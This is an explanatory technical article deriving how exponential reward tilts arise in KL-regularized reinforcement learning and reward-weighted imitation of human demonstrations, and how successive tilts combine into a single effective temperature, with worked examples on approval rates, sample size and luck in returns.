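# How exponential reward tilts combine across reward-weighted imitation and KL-regularized reinforcement learning

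## What does it mean to reweight a human policy by reward?

An exponential reward tilt shifts a probability distribution toward outcomes with higher reward. It multiplies each outcome's probability by the exponential of a constant times that outcome's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The operation is familiar in statistical physics and control theory, and more recently in language model training. In language model training, it describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a starting policy. Imitation of demonstrations weighted by reward aims at a policy of the same form. Developers often run several such steps in a row, each on the output of the last, so it matters how the tilts combine.

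### Policies, rewards and divergence

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the state of the world. For a language model, the state is the prompt and, in the simplest treatment, the action is the whole answer, so π(y) is the probability that policy π gives to answer y. The notation omits the prompt because the mathematics applies to one prompt at a time. A reward r(y) is a single number attached to each answer. It may come from a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, or from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

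Two policies serve as baselines. The human base policy, π_H, is the distribution of answers that people produce before anyone selects among them by reward. Nobody has a formula for it, so in practice researchers use a model that predicts human text. The reference policy, π_ref, is the baseline for measuring how far the policy moves during a given stage of training. The two are the same in the simplest case, where training has a single stage that starts from human behaviour.

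The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets it in terms of evidence. If an observer sees behaviour that comes from π but doesn't know whether π or π_ref produced it, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for π that the observer should expect to get. The paper also points out that KL divergence rises sharply when something very rare becomes common, which is desirable in a safety measure. Raising an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in two requires a divergence of at least 6.2 nats, while raising it from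 25% to 75% can require as little as 0.55 nats, although the absolute change is about the same. KL divergence is not a true distance, because KL(π ‖ π_ref) and KL(π_ref ‖ π) generally differ.

### The objective and its optimum

Training on reward alone tends to eliminate variety in a policy's outputs. If a single answer has the highest reward, the policy with the highest average reward gives that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. Korbak's forum version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives an example from earlier work in which a language model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise.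 Infinitely many sentences contain the word, and repeating it adds no reward, yet the model converged on a narrow set of texts that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

KL-regularized reinforcement learning puts a price on leaving the reference. It maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π[r] is the average reward under π. The temperature β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. Its inverse, λ = 1/β, is the tilt strength, and it will turn out to be the multiplier on reward in the exponent.

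A few lines of algebra are enough to find the best policy. Start by putting both terms under one average:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Let Z be their sum over all answers, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

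π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Writing the denominator as Z π*(y) and taking the constant out of the average gives

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

The last term does not depend on π. The term before it is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, with value β log Z, and any other policy falls short of that value by β KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence is from π to the tilted target, whereas the one in the penalty is from π to the reference. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a similar compact proof, though it uses β for the inverse temperature.

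*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exponential more intuitively, by differentiating the objective J with respect to the probability of each answer. Raising π(y) slightly increases expected reward at the rate r(y) and the penalty at the rate β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every answer, since otherwise shifting probability from one answer to another would raise J. So log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Adding r(y)/β to the log-probability is equivalent to multiplying the probability by exp(r(y)/β).

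The sum Z is the normalizer. When the reference is π_H, its logarithm is the log-partition function:

ψ(λ) = log E_{π_H}[exp(λ r)]

The density ratio of an answer, which is its probability under the tilted policy divided by its probability under the human one, is then exp(λ r(y) − ψ(λ)). At λ = 0 there is no tilt and ψ is zero. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) explains that the slope of ψ at λ is the average reward of the tilted policy, and that ψ is convex, so this average never falls as λ grows. With many prompts, each has its own normalizer, so Tomihari and Sato (2026) write the normalizer as a function of the prompt in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*.

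Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not the policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the reward.

### An example: from 10% approval to 45%

Suppose people give an approved answer to some question 10% of the time. Reward is 1 for an approved answer and 0 for any other, and β = 0.5, so λ = 2. The tilt multiplies the probability of each approved answer by e², about 7.39, and leaves the others unchanged. The probabilities now sum to 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9, or about 1.64. Dividing by this sum raises the approved share from 10% to 0.739 / 1.64, or about 45%.

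The calculation is simpler in log-odds. Odds of 1 to 9 have a logarithm of −2.20, and adding the tilt of 2 gives −0.20, which corresponds to a probability of 45%. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general rule that, for rewards of 0 and 1, a tilt of strength λ adds λ to the log-odds of success, whatever their starting value. In this example, each approved answer becomes 4.5 times as likely as it was among people and each unapproved one 0.61 times as likely, so the proportions among the approved answers don't change.

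| Policy | Approved | KL from π_H (nats) | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human base policy | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Tilted policy, λ = 2 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Human policy, approved answers only | 100% | 2.30 | −0.15 |

At this temperature, a policy that is always right scores lower than the policy before training, because it gains 0.9 in reward but incurs a KL penalty of 1.15 (2.3 nats at 0.5 per nat).

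The effect of a given β depends heavily on the base rate. With β = 0.5 (λ = 2), approval rises from 1% to about 7%, or from 50% to 88%. Dymetman argues for this reason that β is a poor way to specify what one wants, and that a target success rate would be clearer. Reaching 90% takes λ = 4.4 from a base of 10% and λ = 2.2 from a base of 50%. A β of 0.5 is also a mild setting. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that the training code open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05. On a reward of 0 or 1, that would be a tilt strength of 20, enough to make the ideal policy succeed almost always from a base of 10%.

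### Very large β, very small β, and zero probability

As β grows, λ goes to zero and the optimum returns to the reference. As β shrinks, probability concentrates on the answers with the highest reward. If there is a single best answer, the policy ends up giving only that one. If several tie for best, as can happen when answers are either approved or unapproved, the policy approaches the reference restricted to the best answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. The last row of the example's table gives this limit. Dymetman shows that, among all policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

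The derivation lets π range over every possible distribution, but a real model can represent only some of them. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy case of 27 three-token sequences, nine of them valid because the first token matches the last. The policy under training chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not represent the base model restricted to valid sequences. At λ = 5, it put 97% of its probability on three valid sequences and almost none on the other six, which the restricted base model would have given about 49%. At λ = 10, it put 97% on a single valid sequence. A small β is therefore riskier in practice than the ideal limit suggests.

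According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit the KL penalty to a reference. Without this penalty, the equivalence with a tilted reference does not hold, though Lambert adds that training on a model's own samples still favours solutions close to the starting model.

If the reference policy gives an answer probability zero, multiplying by the tilt exp(r/β) leaves it at zero, however large the reward. The KL penalty also rules out such an answer, because KL(π ‖ π_ref) is infinite if π gives it any probability. *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014), a set of lecture slides, explicitly forbids a controller from using a transition that has zero probability without control.

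This protection is weaker for language models than it sounds, because they normally give every possible text some probability, however tiny. A tilt keeps every positive probability above zero and can make a rare answer common. An answer that people give one time in a million reaches a probability of 50% when its reward is 13.8 × β higher than that of every other answer, which is 6.9 at β = 0.5. The range of the reward determines whether this can happen. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, no answer can become more than 7.39 times as likely as it was.

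### Where the result comes from

These ideas predate language models. The largest value of λ E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π_H) over all policies π is ψ(λ), and only the tilted policy attains it. This result is known in probability theory as the Gibbs variational principle. Dividing the expression by λ gives the objective J. Physicists call the tilted policy the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

Control theorists reached the same form in the 2000s. Todorov (2009) minimized the sum of a penalty for being in undesirable states and the KL divergence between a system's controlled behaviour and its passive behaviour, meaning what it would do without control. Hilbert Kappen had independently reached related results in 2005, and in 2010 Brian Ziebart developed maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the reference is uniform over actions. Levine treats these as versions of one framework, control as inference.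 According to Dymetman, researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered the formula.

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues added a Bayesian interpretation, in which the reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood, and the tilted policy is the posterior. They define a yes-or-no event, "this answer is optimal", whose probability given answer y is exp(r(y)), or exp(r(y)/β) with a temperature. This requires every reward to be zero or below, but subtracting a constant from all rewards achieves that without changing the tilted policy. In the example, approved answers would get 0 and the rest −1. The event then has probability 1 given an approved answer and e⁻², about 0.135, given any other. Bayes' rule turns the prior of 10% into 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135), which is again 45%.

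On this view, β determines how much weight to give the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a weak penalty as treating the reward as settled truth and a strong one as producing only a modest update. It also cautions that results about the ideal optimum only suggest what trained models do. Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of this view is that it separates choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly.

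Readers commenting on the forum version disagreed about whether staying near the prior is principled. One called it a hack and argued that it is better to work out what one really cares about, including variety, put that into the reward, and optimize it. Another replied that if human feedback never becomes good enough for hard questions, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing the feedback's mistakes. They seem to disagree mostly about how good the reward can become, which the tilt formula doesn't determine.

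That protection depends on the choice of reference, because the penalty ties a policy only to π_ref. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, π_ref is usually the model from the previous training stage, so it may already be a tilted version of π_H. Even a reference that closely imitates people does not guarantee that the policy will stay close to them. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can have zero divergence from such a reference and still have infinite divergence from the people themselves.

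## When does imitating highly rewarded behaviour produce the same reweighting?

Supervised learning can also be used to approximate a tilted human policy. A developer collects answers that people wrote, gives each one a weight that grows with its reward, and trains a model to predict the weighted answers. With the right weights, the ideal result matches the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The match also depends on who wrote the answers, how many there are, what the model can represent, and whether good outcomes were partly luck.

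### The target is sampler times weight

Suppose the examples come from a sampler q, which is a probability distribution over answers, and that answer y carries a weight w(y) of zero or more. Weighted imitation minimizes

L(π) = −E_q[ w(y) log π(y) ]

Each answer contributes −q(y) w(y) log π(y), so the sampler and the weight matter only through their product. Dividing the product by the average weight, w̄ = E_q[w], turns it into a proper distribution:

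π̃(y) = q(y) w(y) / w̄

The loss is then −w̄ times the average of log π(y) under π̃. Adding and subtracting log π̃(y) inside that average gives

L(π) = w̄ KL(π̃ ‖ π) + a term that does not depend on π

The loss is therefore lowest when π = π̃. If the sampler is the human base policy π_H and the weight is exp(r/β), then π̃(y) = π_H(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. This is also the optimal policy for KL-regularized reinforcement learning when π_H is the reference.

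Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this identity and its converse in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. They work with answers that a model generates and a verifier grades, but the mathematics is the same for human demonstrations. The converse is that if the examples come from the reference policy, only weights proportional to exp(r/β) reproduce the optimum. If the examples come from another sampler q, the weights need an extra factor of π_ref(y)/q(y), because otherwise training fits a tilt of q rather than of π_ref.

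Imitating weighted human demonstrations tilts the demonstrators' distribution, while reinforcement learning from an existing model tilts that model's distribution. The results agree only if the model reproduces the demonstrators' behaviour. If a developer hired experts or threw out bad demonstrations beforehand, q already differs from π_H.

Wrong weights cause a shortfall that more data cannot remove. Shu and colleagues measure it with the formula from the previous section, β KL(π̃ ‖ π*), where π̃ is the fitted policy. In the example with 10% approval and β = 0.5, suppose a developer uses the reward itself as the weight, so that approved answers count fully and others not at all. The fitted policy then always gives an approved answer, while the optimal policy does so 45% of the time. The shortfall is 0.5 × log(1/0.45), or about 0.40, which is the gap between 0.25 and −0.15 in the previous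 section's table. With a base rate of 50%, the same mistake produces a shortfall of only 0.06.

### How the method developed

Learning by reweighted imitation predates language models. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) analysed a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989. They gave conditions that guarantee it raises the average return, meaning the total reward over an episode, even when it changes the model's parameters a great deal. Their proof related the procedure to expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. In the reinforcement learning version, these steps are reweighting the data by reward and refitting the policy.

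Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied this to simulated robot arms. Their method needs positive weights because it treats them as probabilities. Adding a constant is enough when rewards have a known lower limit. Their rewards had no such limit, so they used an exponential. They also let the algorithm re-estimate the scale of the exponent as it learned, which made learning four times as fast in a small test but means that no single β describes the whole run.

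The exponential was a practical choice there, but it also follows from a limit on KL divergence. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) looked for the policy that improves most on the one that collected the data, subject to a cap on the KL divergence between the two. The solution multiplies the original probability of each action by exp((R − V)/β), where R is the return from the action, V is the average return from the same state, R − V is the advantage, and β is the Lagrange multiplier for the cap. They then fit a neural network to this solution by weighted imitation.

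Two of their implementation choices change the target slightly. They trained on a mixture of data from earlier policies, so the reference is that mixture rather than the latest policy. They also capped the weights, because very large weights can destabilize training. Shu and colleagues show that whenever a cap takes effect, it moves the fitted policy away from the optimum.

*CAWR* (Hu, 2025) groups these methods with several later ones that share the exponential target. Hu objects that they stay too close to the data. If the people or policies that produced the data almost never took the good action, the tilted policy may rarely take it either. This is a defect if the goal is good performance, but an argument that rests on staying near human behaviour requires that closeness. One of Hu's remedies is to train more often on the better examples, which changes the sampler and therefore the target.

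### Weighting by the reward itself

Some methods use the reward as the weight without exponentiating it. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, analyse this linear version. Let Q(a) be the expected return after action a, and V the average of Q under the current policy π. One round of training gives

π_next(a) = π(a) Q(a) / V

The log-probability of each action changes by log Q(a) − log V. Under an exponential tilt by Q, it would change by Q(a)/β minus a constant.

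A change in how one measures reward affects the two kinds of weight differently. The table below gives the new probability of the better of two actions that were equally likely before reweighting.

| Expected returns | Linear weights | Exponential weights, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 67% | 88% |
| 11 and 12 | 52% | 88% |
| 10 and 20 | 67% | almost 100% |

With linear weights, adding 10 to both returns nearly removes the reweighting, while multiplying both by 10 leaves it unchanged. With exponential weights, adding a constant has no effect, but changing the scale does. Linear weights therefore require rewards that have a meaningful zero and are never negative.

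A linear update is an exponential tilt whose reward is log Q and whose temperature is 1. If there are two levels of return, a tilt by Q can always match the linear update for some temperature β. With three levels, there is usually no such β. For example, if the returns are 1, 2 and 4, linear weights double at each step, while exponential weights grow by a factor of exp(1/β) and then by the square of that factor.

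Štrupl and colleagues chose linear weights because they could prove that repeating the update leads to an optimal policy, at least when the policy can take any form. They could not rely on exponential weights to do the same, because these can overvalue lucky outcomes.

### Keeping only the successes

The simplest weighting gives successful examples a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, so the model imitates only the successes. This is now a standard step in training language models, where developers generate many answers, check them and fine-tune on the correct ones.

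For a reward of 0 or 1, filtering is the small-β limit of the tilt from the previous section. At β = 0.05, the tilt gives a failure about two billionths of the weight of a success, while filtering gives it zero weight.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that filtering solves an optimization problem constrained by χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. For a single decision, filtering a starting policy π₀ gives the policy with the highest success rate among those within a certain χ² divergence of π₀. This divergence, χ²(π ‖ π₀), is the variance, under π₀, of the ratio π(a)/π₀(a). The limit on the divergence is not set by hand. It equals what Russo calls action-influence, which is the variance of the success probability across actions divided by the square of the average success rate.

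Russo also proves that three quantities are equal at the solution: the relative gain in success (to first order, when there are many steps), the χ² divergence from π₀, and the action-influence. In the example with 10% approval, filtering raises the success rate from 0.1 to 1, a gain of nine times the original rate. The variance of success is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and dividing this by 0.1² also gives 9.

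Filtering can also leave the success rate almost unchanged. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and π₀ picks them equally often. The better action accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so imitating them raises its probability from 50% to 50.5%. The success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%.

Filtering for success is an infinitely strong tilt over outcomes, but it can change the probabilities of actions only a little. An action's average weight is the fraction of the time that it succeeds, so filtering multiplies each action's probability by its success rate. This is the linear update that Štrupl and colleagues studied. If the answer alone determines success, as with a reliable verifier, every success rate is 0 or 1 and the filter removes all failing answers.

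Russo describes filtering as conservative. Exact filtering never lowers the success rate, and a fixed χ² budget restricts rare actions much more tightly than a fixed KL budget. If π₀ takes an action with a small probability δ, a χ² budget limits the new probability to an amount proportional to √δ, while a KL budget allows roughly 1/log(1/δ). But filtering's budget grows as acceptable answers become rarer. When a verifier accepts a fraction p of answers, the action-influence is 1/p − 1, which is always large enough for the policy to succeed every time. Filtering can therefore be conservative in Russo's sense and still move a policy far from what people do. If people give an acceptable answer one time in a million, filtering makes such answers certain, at a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from human behaviour.

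### When people choose among samples

Reward-weighted imitation can happen without anyone computing a reward. The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each prompt, users pick a favourite to enlarge, and the public data set JourneyDB contains the pictures they picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what a model learns from such data.

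They assume that a person who sees K samples picks sample k with probability

exp(r(x_k)) / [ exp(r(x_1)) + … + exp(r(x_K)) ]

This is Luce's choice rule, which extends the usual model of pairwise preferences to larger sets. The reward r describes the person's taste, scaled so that a sample with a reward 1 higher than another's is e times as likely to be chosen.

To find the distribution of the picks, suppose that all K samples come from a distribution p. By symmetry, the probability that the pick is x equals K × p(x) × the chance that x beats K − 1 other samples from p. So choosing multiplies p(x) by the average of

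K exp(r(x)) / [ exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over the K − 1 others ]

Dividing the top and bottom by K leaves exp(r(x)) over the average of K exponentiated rewards. If E_p[exp(r)] is finite, the average approaches it as K grows, and the factor approaches exp(r(x)) / E_p[exp(r)], which is an exponential tilt with λ = 1. When people choose more consistently, the differences in r are larger, so the tilt is stronger.

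The effect is weaker when K is small. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the factor multiplying each sample's probability is always below K, so a choice among four pictures can't make any picture more than four times as likely. In the example with 10% approval, suppose approved answers have a reward 2 higher than the rest. Approved answers then make up about 17% of the picks when people choose between two samples, 25% with four and 39% with sixteen. As K grows, the share approaches the same 45% as before.

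The same reasoning applies if p is human writing. If readers choose which posts survive on a website, a model that trains on the surviving posts imitates a tilted version of π_H, although people wrote every word. The result depends on Luce's rule. If people always pick the best of K samples instead, no exponential tilt describes the resulting distribution exactly. The model of Ferbach and colleagues also assumes that tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change in response to the model, which matters when the process runs for many rounds.

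### Prompts, sample size and the limits of the model

The comparison so far is for one prompt, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. Relaxing any one of these assumptions can make the two methods give different results.

With many prompts, the weights exp(r/β) favour those on which people already do well. The average weight for a prompt x is its normalizer Z(x). At β = 0.5, this is 1.64 for a prompt with 10% approval and 4.19 for one with 50%, so the easier prompt counts 2.6 times as much. A model that can fit every prompt separately still reaches the right policy on both, but a limited model will give up accuracy on the harder prompt to fit the easier one better.

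The correction is to divide each weight by Z(x), which Shu and colleagues estimate by averaging exp(r/β) over the answers to that prompt. This needs several answers per prompt. With only one demonstration, as is often the case in human data sets, the estimate equals that demonstration's own exponentiated reward, so the weight is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary imitation. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by training a second network to predict V, the average return from each state, and subtracting it in the exponent. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the ideal policy for each state unchanged. They found that it still improved results substantially, presumably because it helps the method cope with finite data and a limited network.

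Finite data also limits how strong the tilt can be, because weighting can only promote answers that are in the data set. An answer that people give 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of being missing from 100 demonstrations. Shu and colleagues prove that a policy restricted to the stored answers loses at least β log(1/m), where m is the probability that the ideal policy gives to those answers. More passes over the same data do not help. A real network gives unseen answers some probability, but the weighting provides no information about which of them are good.

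Even when good answers are present, strong weighting makes training rely on few examples. One measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. With 10% approval, 1,000 demonstrations have an effective sample size of about 420 at β = 0.5 and about 100 at β = 0.05. If only one person in a thousand gives an approved answer, the effective sample size of 1,000 demonstrations at β = 0.05 is about one.

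Whether the model can represent the ideal policy π* matters because the two methods measure error in opposite directions. Weighted imitation minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), where π is the trained policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse, KL(π ‖ π*). *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards* (Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans, 2016) compares the two for a uniform reference. Both divergences are zero at the same policy, so the direction makes no difference if the model can represent π*. If it can't, minimizing the forward divergence pushes π to cover everything that π* does, while minimizing the reverse tends to concentrate π on part of it.

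Imitation and reinforcement learning can produce very different policies. Suppose the ideal policy outputs "left left" about half the time and "right right" about half the time, but the model must choose each word independently. Imitation minimizes forward KL, and the best it can do is pick each word at random, so half of its answers are mixtures that the ideal policy almost never gives. Reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL, which penalizes those mixtures heavily, so its best policy gives one of the two good answers nearly every time and rarely gives the other.

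A low imitation loss is therefore weak evidence of a high value of J. Shu and colleagues can convert one into the other only when the trained policy is already close to π* for every answer. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, likewise claims equivalence only for the target, not that practical algorithms reach it. In Fan's experiments with Qwen3 language models, comparable methods made nearly identical updates when the data covered the good answers well, but their updates differed when coverage was poor.

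### When good outcomes are partly luck

The last condition is that an action's reward does not depend on chance. Consider two actions that the base policy takes equally often, with β = 0.5. The safe action always has a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.8 and it is the worse choice.

KL-regularized reinforcement learning uses each action's expected reward. It multiplies the probability of the safe action by exp(1/0.5), about 7.4, and that of the gamble by exp(0.8/0.5), about 5.0. After normalization, the gamble's probability falls from 50% to about 40%.

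Return-weighted imitation weights each demonstration by the return it actually received. A safe demonstration has weight 7.4, a winning gamble has weight exp(2/0.5) (about 54.6), and a losing gamble has weight 1. The average weight of a gamble is therefore 0.4 × 54.6 + 0.6 × 1, or about 22.4. This raises the share of gambles to about 75%, so the trained policy earns less on average than the people it imitated.

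| Method | Share of gambles | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 0.90 |
| KL-regularized RL on expected reward, β = 0.5 | 40% | 0.92 |
| Imitation weighted by exp(return/β), β = 0.5 | 75% | 0.85 |
| Imitation weighted by return | 44% | 0.91 |
| Imitation of demonstrations that returned 2 | 100% | 0.80 |

The two methods differ because reinforcement learning averages the reward and then exponentiates, while imitation exponentiates each return and then averages. Because the exponential curves upward, exponentiating first always gives a result at least as large, and the difference is greatest for actions with variable outcomes. At β = 0.5, imitation weights the gamble as if it had a guaranteed reward of 1.56. The error shrinks as the temperature β rises, and above β ≈ 2.5 imitation favours the safe action.

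Štrupl and colleagues give a nearly identical counterexample, in which the gamble wins a third of the time and the weight is 3 to the power of the reward. The safe action gets a weight of 3, and the gamble gets an average weight of 11/3. They use this example to refute a claim by Peters and Schaal that such transformations leave the best policy unchanged. Linear weights avoid the problem because the average of the returns is the expected return.

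Filtering for high returns can have the same fault. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often give rewards near 0 or 1. Keeping only the demonstrations above a fairly high threshold picks out the reliable action and works better than linear weighting. Raising the threshold further selects the volatile actions, and average reward falls below its starting level.

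One solution is to estimate the expected return of each action and exponentiate that estimate. Peng and colleagues partly did this by replacing some of each observed return with a value network's prediction to reduce noise. Using the raw returns gave somewhat worse results.

Luck does not affect a language model's reward when the reward depends only on the text, as it does with a deterministic verifier or reward model, but it can when the reward comes from something less predictable, such as a live tool or a single human rater. Noise with the same distribution for every answer cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, but noise that differs between answers does not. Suppose two answers have the same average rating, but raters agree exactly about one, while ratings of the other follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.5, imitation weighted by individual ratings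 multiplies the ratio of the divisive answer's probability to the other's by 1.65, compared with the ratio among people.

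## What happens when one reweighting is applied on top of another?

Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate human answers weighted by exp(r₁/β₁), then runs KL-regularized reinforcement learning on that model, using it as the reference policy, with reward r₂ and temperature β₂. If both stages reach their ideal policies, the final policy is the human base policy tilted by exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂).

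### Deriving the addition rule

The first stage gives

π₁(y) = π_H(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁) / Z₁

The second stage tilts π₁ in turn:

π₂(y) = π₁(y) exp(r₂(y)/β₂) / Z₂

Substituting the first line into the second gives

π₂(y) = π_H(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂) / (Z₁ Z₂)

The normalizers Z₁ and Z₂ do not depend on y, so they do not affect the relative probability of any two answers. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the product Z₁Z₂ equals the average of exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂) under π_H. We can therefore compute π₂ from the base policy, the rewards and the temperatures without first computing π₁.

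The order of the stages doesn't affect π₂, because the exponents add up to the same sum in either order. It does affect the intermediate policy, which matters if the developer stops early or releases that model.

Statisticians have treated this property as a requirement for sensible updating. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, studied how to revise beliefs about a quantity using a loss function instead of a full probability model. They required that updating on one observation and then another give the same result as updating on both together. They proved that if the update trades off expected loss against a penalty for leaving the prior, that penalty must be the KL divergence. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, also require that two unrelated subproblems not affect each other's solutions. Within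 a broad family of divergences that includes χ², only KL meets this condition.

### Two stages with the same reward

When both stages use one reward r, the exponent is (1/β₁ + 1/β₂) r. The effective temperature, meaning the single β that would take π_H to π₂ in one stage, therefore satisfies

1/β_eff = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂

Tilt strengths (1/β) add, so the effective temperature is lower than that of either stage. In the example with 10% approval, two stages at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one stage at β = 0.25, since each stage at β = 0.5 adds 2 to the log-odds of approval.

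| Stages at β = 0.5 | Effective temperature | Log-odds | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −2.20 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 3.80 | 98% |

The second stage adds 41 percentage points and the first adds 35, although both use the same β. Shu and colleagues note that average reward rises with tilt strength at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, this variance is largest when half of the answers succeed, so a given β has its greatest effect on a policy that already succeeds about half the time.

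The second stage alone makes each approved answer 1.9 times as likely, but after both stages the model is 8.6 times as likely as people to give that answer. With rewards between 0 and 1, adding the second stage raises the limit from 7.39 to 54.6 on the factor by which any answer's probability can grow.

### Many stages and mirror descent

For K stages with the same reward and the same β, the effective temperature is β/K. Shu and colleagues prove this for repeated weighted imitation in which each round samples from the previous round's policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation for reference resets, where the current policy replaces the reference from time to time during training. Five stages at β = 0.3 have the same ideal result as one stage at β = 0.06. K counts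 completed stages rather than resets, so a run at β = 0.3 that resets five times and then trains to convergence again has six stages and an effective temperature of 0.05.

Shu and colleagues identify this procedure as policy mirror descent. Mirror descent is an optimization method in which each step maximizes a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current solution. Here the solution is a policy, the objective is average reward, and the penalty is β times the KL divergence. The approximation is exact because average reward is already linear in the policy's probabilities. Each step, with step size 1/β, therefore multiplies the current policy by exp(r/β) and normalizes.

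β determines where training ends if the reference is fixed. If the reference follows the policy, β determines only how far each stage moves the policy, so the end point also depends on the number of stages. At β = 10, one stage raises approval from 10% to 10.9%, and sixty stages raise it to 98%.

In tasks with several steps, an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards, so it changes from round to round as the policy changes. POLITEX, a mirror descent algorithm for such tasks, tilts by the sum of all value estimates so far. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) points out that if the estimates are tables or linear functions, a program can compute this sum by adding their entries or weights. After K rounds, the policy is a tilt by the average estimate at temperature β/K, which generally differs from a tilt by the latest estimate.

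Developers have a practical reason to prefer several mild stages to one strong one, even though the ideal result is the same. Strong weights reduce the effective sample size. By the formula of Shu and colleagues, 1,000 samples from π_H with a single tilt at β = 0.25 have an effective size of only about 135. If the developer splits the tilt in two and draws 1,000 new samples from π₁ for the second stage, the effective sizes are about 420 and 600, whereas 2,000 samples from π_H with the single tilt would give only about 270. Sampling from π₁ also finds rare good answers more often, provided that π_H gives them some probability. A series of mild stages chosen for these reasons can easily add up to strong optimization.

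### Choosing the second temperature

A developer who wants a particular total can solve the rule for the second stage:

1/β₂ = 1/β_total − 1/β₁

Raising approval from 10% to 90% requires a total tilt strength of 4.4. A first stage at β = 0.5 contributes 1/0.5 = 2, so the second stage must contribute the remaining 2.4, and β₂ should be 1/2.4, or about 0.42. If the developer forgot the first stage and set β₂ = 1/4.4, or about 0.23, approval would reach 98.5%.

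A whole number of equal stages may not give the desired total. For example, reaching a total of β = 0.2 with stages at β = 0.5 would take two and a half stages. Shu and colleagues show that rounding to the nearest whole number of stages changes the log-probability of any answer by at most the range of the reward divided by 2β, where β is the per-stage value. In this example, that limit is 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adjusting β in the last stage avoids the error.

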